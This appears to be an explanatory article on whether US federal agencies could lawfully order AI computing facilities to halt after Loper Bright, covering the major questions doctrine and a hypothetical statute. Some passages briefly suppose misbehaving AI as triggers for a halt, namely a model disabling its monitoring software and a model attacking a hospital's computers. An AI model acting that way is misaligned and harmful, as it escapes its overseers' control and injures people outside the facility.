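# Loper Bright, the major questions doctrine and federal power to halt AI computing facilities

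## What an agency needs before it can order an AI facility to stop

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, so it has no general power to stop private companies from doing dangerous things. It therefore needs statutory authority to issue a halt order, which is a government order that an AI computing facility stop some or all of its work, temporarily or indefinitely. If the Commerce Department told a company to shut down a frontier compute facility (all or part of a data center where a company trains or runs the most capable AI models), the company's lawyers would first ask which act of Congress allowed the order.

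Agencies have had a harder time showing that a statute authorizes such an order since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to settle the meaning of statutes themselves. The Court has also required clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. As of December 2026, no federal statute provides for licensing frontier compute facilities or expressly grants a power to halt them. An official who wants to stop one must rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the company can argue that those laws don't authorize the order.

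### How a company gets the order into court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. It allows an agency to issue an order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". It also lets anyone harmed by agency action sue in federal court. The court must set the action aside if the agency lacked statutory authority, skipped a required procedure, violated the Constitution, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way.

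Some of these grounds are easier to win on than others. To decide whether an order was arbitrary, a judge asks only whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a sensible explanation. A Cato Institute article, *Chevron Deference Dead, Long Live Deference*, predicts that many disputes over agency action will now be decided under deferential tests like this one. But whether the agency had the power to issue the order at all is a question of law, on which the judge owes it no such deference. So after a serious accident, the company will want to argue about whether the statute authorizes the order, while the agency will want to focus on the accident itself.

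Under the APA, the procedure an agency must follow depends on whether its command is an order, which settles a particular matter, or a rule, which sets policy for the future. An instruction to one operator about one event looks like an order, while an instruction to everyone who crosses some threshold looks like a rule, whatever the agency calls it. Unless it can show good cause to skip the step, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it final, which takes months.

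A company ordered to halt a facility can challenge the order in court without first defying it and waiting for the government to sue. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an environmental compliance order immediately because the order already bound them. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President personally, but a company can usually sue the officials who carry out a presidential instruction.

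### Chevron, Skidmore and major questions

Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. This practice, called Chevron deference after a 1984 Supreme Court case, had two steps, according to CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The judge first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the precise question. If it had, that answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to uphold the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judge thought another reading was better. *Loper Bright* ended this deference in a dispute over a fisheries rule, as Dewey and Jenks (2024) recount in *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary*. By then the Supreme Court had not reached the second step in almost a decade, according to the Congressional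 Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher*. Federal appeals courts were still using the doctrine, so the change matters most in the lower courts, where a fight over a halt order would begin.

A court may still give weight to an agency's view because it is well reasoned, consistent or expert, but the view does not bind the court. This is called Skidmore respect, after a 1944 case about overtime pay. The decision, quoted in the Cato article, allows judges to "resort for guidance" to opinions that an agency has formed from "specialized experience". For example, if an agency's engineers had for ten years treated a cooling failure as grounds for closing a computer hall, and had explained why in published guidance, a judge unsure what the statute meant would take that view seriously. The judge would give much less weight to a theory that the agency first put forward on the morning of the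 shutdown.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear congressional authorization. A plausible reading of general statutory language is not enough. Before Loper Bright overruled Chevron, the doctrine often operated as an exception to Chevron deference, and a court that saw a "major question" would decline to defer to the agency. The doctrine still applies now that Chevron is gone. Under its stronger versions, an agency can have the better reading of the statute and still lose because Congress did not speak clearly enough for a power of that size.

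### What the order would stop

"Stopping a data center" can mean several things, and the statute an agency needs depends on which it has in mind.

The narrowest order would stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. Developers save their progress regularly, so a pause delays them and leaves machines idle but seldom destroys completed work. An order could instead stop a model already in service, which would cut off customers at once. It may also have to cover copies that the developer runs internally, which outsiders cannot see. An order to close a whole building is simpler to describe and to check, but it also stops all other work there, which at a cloud company may include computing for customers with no connection to the danger.

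Grid authorities already have plans for cutting power to data centers. The board of PJM, a regional grid operator, put forward curtailment plans for data centers in July 2026, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to respond to them. The same month, Texas approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies, according to Wilden (2026) in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*. These arrangements show that a large site can be made to reduce its power use quickly. But they exist to keep the electricity supply reliable, and a regulator who used them because an AI model had misbehaved would have to explain how the misbehavior affected that supply. A site with its own generators might also keep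 running without grid power.

### The law in December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, makes AI sites and other large computing loads pay the full cost of the electricity service and grid equipment they need. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the act also deals with curtailment during foreseeable shortages and emergencies. Curtailment of this kind responds to strain on the grid, and nothing in the article suggests a power to stop computing because it is dangerous. A company fighting a halt order might argue that Congress considered data centers and chose to make them pay their grid costs instead of authorizing such orders. That argument deserves only modest weight, since the act is about permits and power lines, and silence about AI safety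 in such a law proves little.

Some proposed bills would create a halt power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before Congress in early December. One would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and another, still a discussion draft, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. None of the three has passed. Eleven other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

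The administration instead has a set of promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September, and in December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Breaking one would embarrass a company but would not give any agency the power to close its data center.

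Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, does not supply this authority either. Section 3 directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

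That sentence, in section 3(c), limits only section 3. It concerns models and does not mention data centers or their electricity. The President declined to create a licensing power there, but did not forbid agencies to use the powers they already had. Section 5(a) preserves "the authority granted by law" to every department and agency, and under section 5(c) nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. So a company could not defeat a halt order just by citing section 3(c). At most, it could quote the passage as a sign of how the administration saw its own role.

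The President's order would not give the agency that power either. It cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no particular statute, and a President cannot give an agency regulatory power over private companies if Congress has withheld it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order expands voluntary oversight without requiring formal licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials have still tried compulsion, and the report notes that the administration had used a separate route to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

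These limits apply to federal agencies acting under federal statutes. *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, which does not govern state agencies, and the major questions doctrine concerns how much power Congress has delegated. If the Texas utility regulator orders a data center to cut its load under Texas law, a court will ask what the Texas legislature authorized and apply Texas rules on how much to defer to the regulator's reading. Those rules differ by state. Florida's voters banned judicial deference to agencies in their state constitution in 2018, while New York's courts still defer on some questions that require technical expertise. A state order can still face other federal obstacles, such as a conflicting federal law. But if a state environmental agency is enforcing a federal clean-air program, a court may interpret the federal statute for itself.

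### One vague statute and two orders

Suppose Congress passed a law saying that the Secretary "shall ensure the safe operation of critical computing facilities and may take such measures as are necessary", without defining any of those words. The Secretary would have a seemingly broad duty but no clear list of powers for carrying it out. "Safe operation" could mean that the building does not catch fire, or that the models inside it do not harm people elsewhere. "Measures" could include a shutdown, or only inspections and repairs.

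The Secretary issues two orders under it. Order A stops one 1-gigawatt campus for 72 hours after a documented incident. Order B stops every training run in the country above 10^27 operations until further notice.

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. This is a rough guide, since the figure is more than a year old and Nvidia sells the chips. Spread evenly over five years, the cost is about $30 million a day, so Order A would idle about $90 million of equipment time, not counting lost sales.

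The threshold in Order B, 10^27 arithmetic operations, is ten times the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report their training runs. A 1-gigawatt campus might hold half a million of Nvidia's 2025-generation chips. If each ran at 40 percent of its top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the campus would perform 5 × 10^20 operations a second and reach the threshold in a little over three weeks. Order A would therefore deprive a developer of about an eighth of the computing time needed for one such run. Order B would let the developer keep its buildings open, serve its existing models and train smaller ones, but the developer could not finish a model above the threshold anywhere in the country and would not know when it could try again.

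Under Chevron deference, the Secretary could have defended Order A easily. Congress had not addressed shutdowns, and a three-day stop after a real incident could reasonably be called a necessary measure. The Secretary would have relied on the same words to defend Order B, but the developers would have answered that a nationwide ban on the largest training runs was a major question, so no deference was due. Now that Chevron has been overruled, even Order A would survive a challenge only if a judge agreed that "measures" includes turning the machines off.

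## How a court reads a vague statute after Loper Bright

A judge deciding whether "measures" includes turning the machines off would start from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a Supreme Court case about who pays for observers on herring boats. A federal fisheries law lets regulators require boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. In that law, Congress required three groups of vessels to pay for their observers, and Atlantic herring boats are not among them. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service still approved a rule that required herring boat owners to hire and pay their own observers on some trips, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

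Several family fishing businesses sued. One appeals judge thought they were plainly right, because Congress had required certain other fleets to pay for observers but not the herring fleet. The other judges on that panel found the statute unclear and accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. A second appeals court also upheld the rule. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether courts should keep deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. On June 28, 2024, six justices overruled Chevron and sent both cases back without deciding who had to pay the observers.

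### The duty to find the best reading

Chief Justice Roberts based the ruling on section 706 of the APA, which directs a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section sets lenient tests for policy choices ("arbitrary" or "capricious") and for findings of fact in a formal hearing (substantial evidence). Congress set none for questions of law, and Roberts took the omission as deliberate.

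The government had argued that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it intends the agency to resolve the question. Roberts answered that much unclear drafting is accidental, because legislators fail to foresee a question or cannot find exact words for it. In lawsuits that involve no agency, judges work out the best meaning of an unclear statute instead of declaring one side's reading acceptable, and they must now do the same when an agency is a party. A statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and if an agency's reading "is not the best, it is not permissible". Roberts added that courts have perhaps the least reason to defer when the unclear words concern the extent of the agency's own power, a point that a company fighting a halt order would make early.

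Because the ruling rests on the APA and not the Constitution, Congress could in principle amend section 706 to restore deference. Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the separation of powers, so such an amendment would face a constitutional challenge.

### What agencies kept

Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices leniently. If the Secretary finds that a model disabled its monitoring software, the judge will ask whether the evidence supports the finding and will not decide the facts anew. Whether that event made the facility "unsafe" is harder to classify, because it is partly a question of what happened and partly a question of what the word means. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Supreme Court accepted an agency's conclusion that a coal-burning railroad was not a coal "producer" because Congress had specifically left that decision to the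 agency. Roberts wrote that such deference reached only decisions closely tied to the facts, not pure questions of law, and that even there the Supreme Court had been far from consistent in applying it.

Courts can also still give an agency's reading respect under Skidmore. According to Roberts, that reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since, and it may be especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Expertise would help more than history in defending an AI halt order. No agency has a decades-old view on closing data centers because of what a model did, but one with good engineers could explain why an operator cannot contain a particular failure while the machines are running.

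The justices also left older decisions in place, so a holding that upheld a specific agency action under Chevron still binds, even though courts no longer use Chevron's method. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, list how far this protection extends among the questions the Court has yet to settle. (Mulvey was a lawyer in the Loper Bright litigation.) No Chevron-era decision upheld an order to stop an AI facility, so the protection does little to help the Secretary.

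Much more valuable to an agency is a finding that Congress gave it discretion. The Supreme Court accepted that this may itself be the best reading of a statute, and described several ways in which Congress does it:

- Congress may tell the agency to define a term. One nuclear safety law requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the definition of that phrase to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
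- It may let the agency "fill up the details" of a program.
- It may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Court's examples include a law under which the Environmental Protection Agency regulates power plants if its head finds this "appropriate and necessary".

Words of any of these kinds are an express delegation, although Roberts used "expressly" only for the power to define a term. Once a court finds such a delegation, it sets the limits of the delegated power and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. Inside those limits, the agency may choose an option the judge would have rejected. Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) that none of the statutes the Court cited uses a set formula. Congress therefore does not need particular wording to delegate, but an agency can no longer treat ambiguity alone as a delegation.

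### How courts have used the new rule

Net neutrality shows how the end of Chevron deference can reverse a result. The policy bars internet providers from slowing down or blocking particular websites for commercial reasons. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose it on providers only if they sell a "telecommunications service", which carries data unchanged, and not an "information service", which offers customers the capability to retrieve, store or process information. The FCC put broadband in the telecommunications category in 2015, took it out in 2018 and put it back in 2024. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions under Chevron, although they contradicted each other. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) struck down the 2024 version.

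The three judges started with the statute's definition of an information service, which covers the "offering of a capability" for retrieving information. They found that dictionaries from the 1990s, when Congress wrote the definition, defined "capability" as an ability. Broadband gives customers the ability to retrieve a film from Netflix's servers, so the provider sells an information service even though Netflix stores the film. The judges found support elsewhere in the same act, where Congress praised an internet with little regulation, and in the FCC's own position from 1998 until 2015. They acknowledged the agency's technical expertise but held that it could not override plain words. They did not need the major questions doctrine because the statute's text had decided the case.

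The same ruling limits two of the protections that agencies kept. In 2005 the Supreme Court had upheld an FCC decision that classified cable internet as an information service, and the providers argued that this precedent settled the matter in their favor. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that an old Chevron decision protects only the specific agency action that the earlier court approved. The ruling also limits express delegation. For mobile broadband, the FCC relied on a provision that lets it define "the public switched network" by regulation, and it had stretched the definition to include internet addresses. The judges said that the phrase meant the telephone network when Congress wrote it in 1993, and that the power to define a term did not include changing its original meaning. If Congress let an agency define "critical computing facility", the agency would face the same limit.

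Few agencies have gone back and forth as the FCC did. Research by Bressman and Stack, described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, found that agencies rarely reversed readings that courts had upheld under Chevron. A first-ever halt order would have neither reversals nor a steady practice behind it.

Agencies can still win on a statute's words alone. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a 2022 rule on "ghost guns", which people assemble at home from kits. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Gun makers and hobbyists challenged the whole rule before the government had enforced it, arguing that the act covers no kits. The challenge failed because the act plainly covered one kit the Court examined, which contained every part of a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common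 tools. The Court left less complete kits for later cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What VanDerStok Says about Agency Interpretations of Statutes* (2025) notes that the Court mentioned Loper Bright only in passing.

*VanDerStok* helps the government because it allows a statute to cover a product nobody had in mind when Congress passed it, provided the words fit. It could also help defend a general rule like Order B, the hypothetical ban on the largest training runs, because the government could argue that the whole rule stands if the statute covers even some of those runs. But the Court applied this demanding test partly because the challengers had not disputed it, so that argument is not secure. Order A, the 72-hour stop, concerns one named campus, so a judge would have to decide whether the statute covers that campus.

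In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the agency won for a different reason. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. An appeals court faulted the board's environmental study for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It confirmed, in a sentence that Mulvey and Pepson quote, that courts generally review an agency's reading of a statute afresh. But it held that the proper scope and detail of an environmental study are largely for the agency to judge, and that courts owe that judgment substantial deference. The Secretary would want the court to treat Order A like this case, as a dispute about how much evidence justifies how long a stop, while the company would want it treated like the net neutrality case.

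### How much has changed

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. They counted a decision as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court then struck down the rule on other grounds.

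| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older Chevron decision settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading without such discretion | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) provides the usual baseline for the period before *Loper Bright*. It covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. Agencies won 71 percent of the time, and their win rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the court applied *Chevron* deference than when it did not.

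The drop from 71 to 57 percent is a rough measure, because the two studies chose their cases differently and agencies may have been defending different sorts of rules. The 89 percent figure also needs care, because a judge who already favors the agency may be more likely to describe the statute as giving it discretion. Still, the table suggests that a government lawyer should focus on showing that the statute gives the agency discretion. Skidmore respect made almost no difference by comparison. Courts considered it in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won eight of those.

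People still disagree about Loper Bright despite these figures. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats agencies' lower win rate as evidence that judges are doing the job the Court gave them. The Justice Department has stressed that appeals courts still mostly uphold agencies' readings (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026). Both can be right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Sohoni quotes, guessed early on that it would be surprisingly small if the rate at which courts strike down agency action rose by 3 or 4 percent, and shockingly large if it rose by 30 or 40 percent. If he meant percentage points, a rise of 14 points falls between the two.

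*Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (Desai 2025) gives the fullest reasons for expecting the decision to have small effects. Desai reads it mainly as a declaration that courts have the last word on law. Judges can still consider everything they weighed under Chevron, now through delegation and Skidmore respect. They also know no more about fisheries or pollution than before, and have no more time to learn. Desai argues that the Court left open the judges' role in the many disputes that mix law with fact, and cites Ben Merriman, who says that most agency action never leads to a lawsuit. *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron* (Orr, Trinh and Yin 2026) gives the expectation of small effects some historical support, since it found that the Food and Drug Administration won about as often before Chevron as after it.

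Those who expect large effects point to the number of questions that have moved from agencies to judges. Justice Kagan warned in dissent that judges would now decide scientific and technical questions and weigh competing policy goals, work that Congress had meant for agencies. In comments collected by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), Andy Mergen foresaw instability for industries that rely on clear signals from regulators. Some cases support this view. OCWR's *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a Labor Department rule that a trial court upheld under Chevron and an appeals court threw out under Loper Bright. Judges also vary widely in how they apply the decision. Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* concludes that they share no real framework, which makes results hard to predict from one court to the next.

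Agencies will recover much of the freedom they had before Loper Bright if courts readily find that statutes delegate discretion to them, but not if courts insist on something close to an explicit grant.

For a halt order under a vague statute, those who expect Loper Bright to have large effects have the stronger argument. Most agency action never reaches court, but the company would almost certainly sue over a shutdown. The agency would have no settled practice to cite, and the dispute would be about the reach of its own power. Desai's point about mixed questions also applies, but it helps the Secretary only after the court has decided that the statute allows a shutdown at all.

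### The invented statute, word by word

The invented statute requires the Secretary to "ensure the safe operation of critical computing facilities" and permits "such measures as are necessary".

To "ensure" something is to make certain of it. Under Chevron, the Secretary could have argued that Congress would not demand a result without supplying the power to achieve it, and a court would probably have called that reasonable. A court today is more likely to treat "ensure" as a statement of purpose and look for the power in the second half of the sentence. The word still helps the Secretary, because a judge undecided between two readings of "measures" has a reason to prefer the one that lets the Secretary achieve the required result.

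Chevron would have let the Secretary choose between a narrow meaning of "safe operation," limited to the building and its equipment, and a broad one that includes harm the models cause elsewhere. The judge must now choose. The government can point out that the safe operation of a nuclear plant includes the safety of people who live downwind. The company will answer that radiation escapes from the plant itself, whereas a model's output does harm only when somebody uses it, and that Congress wrote about facilities and did not mention models. The rest of the act would probably decide the point. Neighboring sections on sprinklers, backup power and fences would favor the narrow meaning, while sections on stolen model weights and cyberattacks would favor the broad one. A judge would also find the broad meaning more natural in a law from 2026 than in one from 2006. Based on the sentence alone, the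 narrow reading is somewhat more likely to prevail.

In ordinary English a "measure" is a step toward some end, and switching off a machine is a step. A court would probably agree that the word can include a temporary stop, as it would have under Chevron. The company has two decent replies. The first is that the Secretary "may take" measures, which could mean only sending inspectors or issuing warnings, not giving orders to a private business. Congress used stronger words in the fisheries law, which allows plans to "prescribe" measures, requirements and restrictions. The second reply, which the herring fishermen also made, is that if another section of the act lets the Secretary close a different kind of facility after a hearing, Congress knew how to grant a power to close facilities and did not grant it here.

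It is uncertain whether "**necessary**" counts as an express delegation. The Supreme Court's list includes "appropriate" and "reasonable", but "necessary" appears only in the phrase "appropriate and necessary". Goodwin and Holm note that the Court did not make clear whether the list is complete. The word calls for judgment, which favors the Secretary. But "necessary" is stricter than "appropriate", and the invented statute does not add "as the Secretary finds", while the power plant law has a similar phrase for the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The fisheries law also has a similar clause, for measures "determined to be necessary and appropriate", but the justices described it without deciding whether it covered the observer fees. In *VanDerStok*, the agency had relied on its power to make rules "necessary to carry out" the gun law, but the Supreme Court decided for itself what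 counted as a firearm.

A court would most likely read "necessary" as giving the Secretary some discretion to choose among measures the statute already allows, but not to decide what "safe operation" means or to add new kinds of measures. The immigration case *Moctezuma-Reyes*, which OCWR also summarizes, shows the risk for the government. The court in that case found no grant of discretion in the statute and interpreted the language itself.

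To defend Order A, the Secretary would first have to persuade the judge that the incident concerned "safe operation" and that a shutdown is a "measure". If a cooling system had failed and started a fire, the Secretary should be able to win both points, and could then justify choosing 72 hours rather than 24 with a sensible explanation. If a model had attacked a hospital's computers while the building ran normally, the government would need the broad meaning of "safe operation", and a judge who rejected that meaning could strike down the order on that ground alone.

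Order B is harder to defend because it applies to facilities where nothing has gone wrong and depends on the size of a computation. Under the narrow meaning, the Secretary would have to explain why a training run above 10^27 operations makes a building more dangerous than several smaller runs on the same machines, and there is no obvious explanation. Under the broad meaning, the order might fit the statute's words, but the developers would then invoke the major questions doctrine.

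## When a halt order becomes a major question

The developers' best argument against Order B is that Congress would not have used a phrase as loose as "such measures as are necessary" to let an official ban large training runs nationwide. That argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which a court first asks whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power. The agency must show what the Supreme Court called "clear congressional authorization" in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) only if it is claiming such a power.

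The statute is so vague that the Secretary would probably lose at the second step, so nearly everything depends on the first. The invented statute is no clearer than a 1944 public health law that lets officials fight disease by fumigation, pest control and "other measures" they judge necessary. In 2021 the justices called that law a "wafer-thin reed" on which to rest a nationwide ban on evictions.

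The justices have never said how big a power must be to count as extraordinary. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, concluded that nobody could know which decisions of a new AI regulator would qualify. A Cato Institute article, *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions*, found that the Court's 2022 opinion in that case gave lower courts little guidance. The Brookings writers wondered whether the doctrine was just a way to strike down Democratic policies. That looks less likely after *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which three of the six justices who rejected President Trump's emergency tariffs relied on the doctrine.

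Without a definition of a major question, lawyers argue from past cases. Agencies lost at the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The agency won in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022).

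| Case | Statutory words | Power the agency claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* | Articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Regulate tobacco, and perhaps ban it | More than 400,000 deaths a year from smoking |
| *Utility Air* | "air pollutant" | Require greenhouse gas permits, even for hotels and offices | Sites needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million |
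| *Alabama Realtors* | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop evictions in most of the country | At least 6 million tenants at risk; nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Require COVID-19 vaccination or weekly tests | 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia* | "best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal | Coal's share would fall from 38% to 27%; billions of dollars in costs |
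| *Nebraska* | "waive or modify" | Cancel student debt | 43 million borrowers; $430 billion |
| *Missouri* | Conditions the Secretary "finds necessary" for patients' health and safety | Require vaccination of staff at facilities that take federal health funds | About 10 million workers |

### Cost and reach

Cost is the easiest sign to measure. In *Nebraska*, the Supreme Court said the loan plan would cost about ten times the amount that had been enough to raise a major question in the eviction case. In a separate opinion in *West Virginia*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that an agency needs clear authorization to regulate a significant part of the economy or make private parties spend billions of dollars.

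Order A's $90 million in idle equipment time is roughly one five-hundredth of the figure in the eviction case. The total stays that low because the order has an end date. At $30 million a day, an open-ended stop at the same campus would pass $1 billion in about five weeks.

The cost of Order B is harder to estimate because developers could still use their machines to run existing models or train smaller ones. If the order left the equivalent of five 1-gigawatt campuses without useful work for a year, the idle equipment alone would cost about $55 billion, more than the eviction figure. Developers would also lose any income from the models they couldn't train. A court would almost certainly count that as a large economic effect.

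Even if an AI catastrophe would cost far more than $55 billion, as the Secretary might argue, that would not show that Congress chose this agency to prevent it. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country and still ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate it.

### Old laws and new powers

Judges are suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old law. For more than forty years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based emissions limits of the kind at issue in *West Virginia* on measures that would make a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without producing less electricity or paying for cleaner generation elsewhere. The Supreme Court called this an "unheralded power" and noted that EPA had based it on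 a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act.

The student loan plan had the same weakness. Education secretaries had used their power to "waive or modify" loan rules for small changes, such as reducing the number of tax forms borrowers had to file. The Supreme Court said the new plan modified the old rules only in the sense that the French Revolution "modified" the status of the nobility. The FDA's position was even weaker because it had told Congress for decades that it had no authority over tobacco.

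How much this sign hurts a halt order depends on the age of the statute. If Congress passed the invented law last year, the lack of earlier shutdowns proves nothing. An official who relied on a law from the 1950s or 1970s would have to explain why nobody had used it this way before. The obvious explanation, that frontier compute facilities did not exist, is fair but incomplete, and it would help Order A more than Order B. Regulators have long stopped dangerous equipment at a single site for a short time. For example, federal inspectors order miners out of unsafe mines under a statute that expressly allows it. But no federal agency has ever banned computations above a certain size.

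### Whether the agency knows the subject

Courts also ask whether the agency is equipped to make the decision. When EPA asked Congress for money to carry out its coal plan, it wrote that the work needed "technical and policy expertise not traditionally needed" in its rulemaking, and the Supreme Court later quoted that statement against the agency. In the eviction case, the CDC, an agency responsible for disease control, was in effect regulating landlords.

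The distinction in *NFIB v. OSHA* is finer and more useful here. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, may regulate dangers that come from work. The majority held that COVID-19 was mostly a danger people faced everywhere, including at home and at sports events. But it added that OSHA could plainly issue targeted rules where the job itself created a special danger, as it does for researchers who handle the virus.

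If Order A followed a fire in the cooling system, the Secretary would be in much the same position as OSHA protecting those researchers, because the danger would come from the facility and the agency's engineers would understand it. If the order instead followed a model's attack on a hospital, the answer might depend on whom the agency employs, because a department with AI evaluators could make a much better case than one with only electrical inspectors.

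The Secretary needs more than technical knowledge to issue Order B. Someone has to decide whether the country should give up the benefits of larger models, for how long, and what happens if foreign developers keep going. That resembles deciding how much of the nation's electricity should come from coal, a decision the justices thought Congress would have kept for itself.

### What Congress has refused to do

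An agency's claim looks weaker if Congress has considered the same policy and rejected it. Lawmakers had rejected several carbon trading bills before EPA adopted something close to carbon trading. They had extended the eviction ban once, by a month, and then let it lapse. None of the six laws they had passed on smoking and health since 1965 gave the FDA control over tobacco.

The evidence on AI is thinner because bills to create a halt power are pending and have not failed. A company would still argue that nobody would draft a bill for emergency halting orders if the government could already issue them. That argument does not deserve much weight, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt about a power that may already exist.

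Courts also consider political controversy. In an earlier case about assisted suicide, which *West Virginia* cites, the justices were warier of a claimed power because the country was having an "earnest and profound debate" about the issue. The debate over whether to limit the training of powerful AI models is of that kind, unlike a dispute over whether one damaged campus should reopen on Tuesday or Friday.

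For Gorsuch, another sign is that the agency has moved into a subject that states normally regulate. This could count more against Order A than against Order B, because states and cities usually handle fire and building safety but have not traditionally controlled the size of computations. McGarity's *When Canons Can Corrupt* lists federalism and property rights as separate subjects on which courts demand clear statutory language. A company could therefore raise both even if a judge decided that a three-day stop was not "major".

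### Why the mandate for health workers survived

On the same day in January 2022, the Court ruled on two vaccine mandates that each covered millions of people and had no exact precedent. It blocked the workplace mandate 6–3 in *NFIB v. OSHA* and allowed the health worker mandate 5–4 in *Biden v. Missouri*.

The difference lay mostly in how well the measure fitted the agency's usual work. The Secretary of Health and Human Services sets conditions for hospitals and nursing homes that take Medicare and Medicaid money, and had long required them to run infection-control programs. Stopping staff from infecting patients was an obvious part of that job. Health workers also commonly needed other vaccinations, usually under state law. The majority conceded that the mandate went further than earlier conditions, but noted that the Secretary had never faced an infection problem on this scale.

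So a power is not extraordinary just because it affects many people, and a new problem can justify a stronger version of a familiar measure. The Secretary defending Order A would rely heavily on both points. But the health statute covered whatever the health secretary "finds necessary", and the invented statute has no such words. The health statute also attached conditions to federal money instead of commanding private companies directly. Even with those advantages, the mandate survived by one vote, and Gorsuch and Barrett were among the dissenters.

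### Three accounts of the doctrine

The justices disagree about why they should demand clear authorization, and they set out their positions most recently in separate opinions in the tariff case.

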